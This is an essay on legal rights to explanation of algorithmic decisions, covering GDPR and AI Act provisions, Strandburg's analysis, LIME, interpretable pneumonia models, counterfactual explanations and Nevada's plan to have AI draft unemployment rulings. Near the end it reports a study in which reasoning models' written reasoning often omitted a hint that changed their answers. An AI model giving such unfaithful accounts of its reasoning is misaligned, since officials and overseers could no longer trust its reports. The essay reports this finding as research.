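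That conclusion assumes that the other links work. Strandburg admits that notice and comment, the main channel between American agencies and the public, has a mixed record. Marissa Martino Golden's 1998 study, which she cites, found that the federal road-safety and environmental agencies received no comments from individual citizens on the rules examined. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's 2005 study of three other proceedings found that individuals sent between 72 and 99 percent of the comments, but in two of the three, nearly all of these were form letters. Strandburg expects advocacy groups to do much of the work and to acquire the technical expertise they need. But she concedes that small groups may struggle to keep up with the many models that local offices buy.

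An individual right can also bring the other links into use. In the Austrian case, it was CK, not an inspector, who discovered the contradictory scores, because she wanted a phone contract and had a right to ask about the refusal. Her case led to a rule that now binds every credit agency in the EU. If Strandburg is right that explanations show respect for the people affected, a claimant also has an interest in being answered that no inspector's report can satisfy. Strandburg's account therefore does more to show what an individual right depends on than to weaken the case for having one, though it does undermine the idea that such a right would be enough.

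### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

The EU has since added a second right, in Article 86 of its AI Act of 2024. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, credit and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output, so the worker could invoke it even if an official had weighed the score carefully. The deployer, here the benefits office, must provide the explanation, not the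 company that built the model.

It is less clear whether the right is already usable. Most of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Shortly before that date, legislators amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postpone sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They leave other dates unchanged unless they specifically address them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The right to explanation is still in Chapter IX, under remedies, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, which shows the Act as of July 27, 2026. Article 86 therefore apparently took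 effect on August 2, 2026.

However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that the right therefore applies to nothing until then. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and a court may have to decide.

The postponed sections also contain the developer's duties to document a high-risk system and to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. If the right already applies, a benefits office may owe the worker an explanation more than a year before its supplier owes the office the information needed to write one. In Strandburg's terms, the EU would be requiring the last link in the chain of explanation before the earlier links it depends on.

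The GDPR itself has not changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would, among other things, reword Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected a narrower definition of personal data, which would also have reduced the reach of Article 15. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position four days later, so negotiations on a final text could not begin.

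### What the two rights are good for

Of Strandburg's five purposes, the GDPR right best serves accuracy, because the Court tied it closely to contesting a decision. Telling people what would have changed the result can also aid compliance, if the features reflect what the law requires. The right does less for fairness, unless a regulator or consumer group collects many explanations. Article 86 may come to serve much the same purposes. BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under it must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

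The right to explanation serves legitimacy and dignity less well, because both require a justification and the Court has so far required only a description. Suppose the agency had told CK that she would have got the contract with a different home address. That might well have satisfied the Court's test, but she would still not know why her address should count against her.

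## What can be explained about an opaque model, and the limits of post-hoc methods

Article 86 and the GDPR both oblige someone to explain a model's part in a decision, even when nobody can follow the model. In the 2019 essay, Strandburg argues that more can be explained in such cases than people assume. Only the mapping, the calculation that turns a person's features into a prediction, is inscrutable. People made the choices that went into the rest of the tool, and they can explain those choices as they would an ordinary rule.

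### Five components and a record

Strandburg lists five components of a decision tool that its makers can explain. The examples here come from the benefits case:

1. **The division of labor between the model and officials.** The model might assess fitness for work, while an official checks whether the claimant lives in the country.
2. **The criterion the model assesses.** Someone has to define "unable to work".
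3. **The outcome variable that stands in for the criterion.** The developer used officials' past decisions.
4. **The features the model treats as evidence.** One of them is the number of missed appointments.
5. **The combination scheme.** This tells the official how to weigh the score against everything else in the file.

A disability charity could understand this list without hiring a data scientist. Before the office refused anyone, the charity could ask how officials used to treat people who missed appointments.

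Other choices are not visible in the finished tool, but developers can write them down as they go. They can record why they picked the training data and the learning algorithm, how they tested the model, and why they thought the results were good enough. Strandburg considers the most important entries to be the test results and the sources and demographics of the training data. She compares them to the statistics that agencies already file in support of a rule.

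Based on this division, Strandburg proposes that agencies publish the five components for comment as part of the rule itself. They would put summaries of the training data and the test results in the rulemaking record, where they would be open to review like the rest of the record. Where the law requires disclosure, trade secrecy would not excuse anyone from explaining the components, because they are policy choices. Agencies would also refuse to sign confidentiality agreements covering the summaries. Strandburg would normally keep the training data themselves confidential to protect the people they describe, and might allow secrecy for some technical settings. She describes what an adequate explanation would contain, but not when the law requires one.

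Strandburg rejects two simpler policies, one of which is a general ban on inscrutable models. Readers of an ordinary published rule can work out how it would treat any case they can imagine, but an agency can't publish an inscrutable model in a form that allows this. If notice and comment requires such a form, these models can never be part of a rule. Strandburg accepts this result for some decisions but thinks a general ban might backfire, because policymakers want these tools and agencies and courts might respond by narrowing what the duty to explain covers.

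The other policy is to pretend that the tool isn't a rule. Strandburg suspects that this is closer to what agencies do, and thinks it is, if anything, worse, because the public loses even the explanations that are available. In criminal sentencing, courts seem to treat a risk score as a kind of factual evidence about the defendant, even though the formula behind it is a rule because it is applied to every defendant.

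Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes similar behavior with ordinary software. The US Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use a program that leads them through a series of screens and generates the official explanation of each decision. The immigration agency ICE removed its risk assessment tool's option to recommend release, without formal rulemaking, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half. Talbert wants agencies to disclose design features like these, though not their source code. Outsiders are even less likely to notice a policy that a model has learned from old files than a change in detention policy made by deleting a menu option.

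### What nobody can foresee

Strandburg concedes that the components and the record do not replace a rule that people can read. The main loss concerns generalizability. A model can miss facts that are rare, hard to record, peculiar to one person or only recently relevant, as Strandburg and John Nay point out in a chapter the essay quotes.

In ordinary decision systems, the people who write a rule can guard against such gaps in two ways. They can read the draft and try to imagine cases it would handle badly, and they can leave adjudicators some freedom to deal with cases that nobody imagined.

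If a new illness had symptoms that come and go, a doctor who read a draft rule about being "unable to hold any regular job" could point out that it doesn't cover people who are well on most days. If a model replaced the rule, the doctor could invent a patient's file and see what score it gets. That is worth doing, but it tests only one file, and without a rule to read, the doctor has to guess which files might cause trouble.

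Strandburg contrasts the sentencing guidelines, which judges must understand before they can sensibly depart from them, with the blood-alcohol limit, which a court can apply without knowing how the legislature chose the number. Adjudicators can therefore use an inscrutable model much more easily as a fixed limit than as advice.

This leaves the benefits office with two poor options. It can't make allowances for an unusual claimant if the score is binding, and if the score is advisory, officials have no good way to tell which claimants are unusual for the model. Strandburg refers readers to her companion chapter on adjudicators for the details, but she concludes in this essay that inscrutability limits the combination schemes an agency can use.

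### The wolf in the snow

Post-hoc interpretability methods are meant to recover some of what people lose when they can't read the rule. Strandburg's first test of them comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME. LIME explains how a model classified a photograph by dividing the picture into patches, making many copies with some of the patches hidden, and running the copies through the model. It then fits a second, simple model to the results and reports which patches most affected the classification.

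Formally, LIME searches for the simple model *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *f* is the opaque model, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the altered copies, *π* gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and *Ω* penalizes complexity. The explanation is therefore a compromise between fidelity and simplicity, and it holds only near the case in question.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The two errors were a husky in snow labeled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled as a husky. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10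 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Strandburg cites this study as a case where approximate explanations helped people find a generalizability problem. The explanations did help, but the test was easy because the researchers had planted the fault themselves and it was something anyone can see and name. Nearly half the students suspected snow before they saw any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the same photographs twice without explanations.

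*LIMEtree* (2020) questions one way LIME hides a patch of an image, which is to paint it with its average color. A patch of snow painted this way is off-white and still looks like snow, so the model's output may barely change and the explanation may misjudge how much the snow matters. A LIME explanation can therefore depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the model. The wolf classifier still relied on snow, as the 60 further photographs made plain.

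Another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* is closer to Strandburg's concern, because nobody planted the fault. A classifier learned to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, partly from clues such as the senders' names. It scored 94.0 percent in the usual test but 57.3 percent on religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of those clues scored 88.6 percent in the usual test and 69.0 percent on the websites. An agency that looked only at the usual test would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, were good at picking the better one once they saw which words each relied on.

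### Asthma and pneumonia

Strandburg's second case is a real one from the mid-1990s, when researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. A less accurate program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

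Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they didn't know what else the networks might have learned, for example about pregnant women, so they chose a simpler model.

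Strandburg calls the opaque model "deep learning", which is an anachronism for neural networks of the mid-1990s. She also describes the readable model as less accurate, which is true of the rule-learning program but not of the model Caruana and colleagues built two decades later. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352, using 46 features per patient. The model has a graph of risk for each feature and for ten pairs of features, and it adds up a patient's points from all of them. A doctor who sees that the asthma graph lowers the predicted risk can delete or redraw it.

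This readable model was also the most accurate of the five compared. The comparison measured accuracy as the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The readable model scored 0.857, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model roughly matched them. Strandburg is right that a more complicated function can always fit the training data more closely, but here the added complexity improved predictions for new patients little or not at all.

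People who inspect a readable model to find faults in an opaque one trained on the same data will find only the faults that the two models share. The new model also treated chest pain and chronic lung disease as signs of lower risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, adds that the 1990s rules had not revealed the problems with chest pain and heart disease, although the neural networks had probably learned them.

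Being able to read a pattern in a model doesn't always show whether the pattern is a fault. Doctors can recognize an error about asthma because they know it is dangerous in a pneumonia patient. But the model's graph for age jumps at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or the model had made a mistake. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the jump is nonintuitive, even though it is easy to read.

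Strandburg concludes from the two cases that it "remains uncertain" whether any technical method can replace people reading a rule. She leaves agenda setters, including the public where appropriate, to decide whether a tool's benefits justify the remaining risk. That seems fair, because the wolf study shows that a post-hoc method can confirm a fault people can recognize, and the pneumonia study shows why people may still want a readable model.

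### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, without approximating the model. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in a 2018 article, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*.

In the benefits case, suppose the office grants claims with a score of at least 0.60, and the worker scored 0.58. A program changes the worker's file a little at a time and runs each version through the model. With three missed appointments instead of four, the score is 0.62. The office can then tell the worker that it would have granted the claim with one fewer missed appointment. This is true of the model, however opaque it is, because the program ran that version of the file through it.

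However, many such statements may apply to the same refusal. A slightly higher age or a different postcode might also have lifted the score above 0.60, so someone has to choose which change to report. An office that does not want to discuss postcodes can report the appointments instead. If the developer has retrained the model, the advice may also be out of date by the time the worker applies again.

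Most importantly, the worker learns what to change but not why appointments should count. The worker's obvious reply is that pain caused the absences, but a counterfactual explanation gives no reason for counting appointments that this reply could rebut. In her 2016 slides, Strandburg doubts that every version of interpretability can justify a decision and adds that "transparency alone is not justification". She doesn't name a method there, and the slides predate the article on counterfactuals, but the remark applies well to them.

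### A hopeful view and a skeptical one

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, were more optimistic. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, they reviewed when American law demands explanations from people and found that the explanations it requires usually cover whether and how certain factors affected the result. Giving such an explanation doesn't require following the whole calculation, just as a court doesn't need to trace signals through a judge's neurons. An investigator who suspects a lender of discrimination can change only the applicant's race in the file and see whether the decision changes.

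"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" treats the explanation as the output of a separate system, which regulators can test. If the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do when someone changes the inputs slightly, it is faithful for inputs close to the original. A regulator could require this for a certain share of cases, or only for certain kinds of case. Since the testing is external, the company need not reveal how its model works. The paper recommends that, for now, the law should hold AI systems to a standard of explanation similar to the one it applies to people.

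Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge practical difficulties. Designers have to know in advance which factors people will ask about. If a model uses photographs of faces, someone testing it for sex discrimination needs a second face that differs only in sex. A model can also infer a person's race or age from shopping records, and nobody can check for this without collecting that sensitive information.

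The explanations they have in mind are descriptive in Strandburg's sense. In the benefits case, testing the model from outside would reveal that missed appointments lower the score, but not which outcome variable the developer chose. The worker would learn the outcome variable only if the agency had to disclose it, as Strandburg proposes.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, reject post-hoc explanations of the LIME type as "insincere-by-design". They imagine a law school that uses college grades and an admission test to predict which applicants will do well, with invented data for 150 applicants. A simple formula misclassifies nine of them, and a small neural network misclassifies six. If the school uses the network, it can explain a rejection with a straight line that roughly follows the network's curved boundary. The line works for applicants with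 test scores near 165, but an applicant with a score of 175 who relied on it would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network would reject anything below 3.4.

A defender of LIME would answer that the method draws a new line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse. They compare it to someone who turns down a date for being under six feet tall and a month later is seeing a man of five foot eight. The comparison is a little unfair, because a lender may properly refuse one person for low income and another for missed payments. If a model weighs factors differently for different people, accurate explanations of its decisions will differ too. The problem is that the applicant with 175 cannot know how far to rely on the explanation. Testing of the kind that Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose could supply that information, though probably not in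 a form that most applicants could use.

Babic and Cohen would rather have agencies and firms use readable models where appropriate, and admit openly that this sometimes reduces accuracy. The pneumonia study suggests that the loss can be close to zero when the data consist of a few dozen measurements with clear meanings, as a benefits file mostly does. The loss may be much larger for X-ray images or free text. Babic and Cohen's charge of insincerity is also weaker against counterfactual explanations, which report what the model actually does with a changed file.

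### Reasons written by language models

Language models can now write an explanation that reads like an official's letter, but it may not reflect what produced the result. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, and answering multiple-choice questions is different from deciding a benefits claim. Still, the result gives officials a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of what influenced it.

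That would not be fatal for Strandburg, since she doesn't expect human reasons to be such a record either. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) worries instead that nobody will have thought about the case. His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google service in unemployment appeals. The system reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends a ruling with a supporting analysis. A human referee signs the ruling if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the department investigates the discrepancy. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

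These arrangements encourage referees to agree, because signing finishes the task while objecting starts an inquiry. Mistakes may also be hard to undo, since a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. The plan weakens the "show your work" effect because a referee who receives a finished draft has not done the work behind it.

Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing fishing licenses, as long as people can appeal to a human. For most other decisions, he thinks the responsible official has to do the reasoning. He draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider objections to a development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The minister relied on a summary, and the judges held that he had to know what was in the objections and apply his own mind to them, although staff could help.

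Pasquale also argues that a language model merely predicts words and cannot understand a claimant's plight. The argument from *Tickner* is better because it doesn't depend on how well the machine reasons. Even if the minister's summary had been excellent, he would still have failed in his duty. American law puts more weight on explanation than on consideration, so a claimant in Nevada may not be able to invoke such a duty. Pasquale wants courts to revive duties of this kind, but he concedes that it may be very hard to tell afterwards whether an official weighed the losing side's arguments or left that to a machine.
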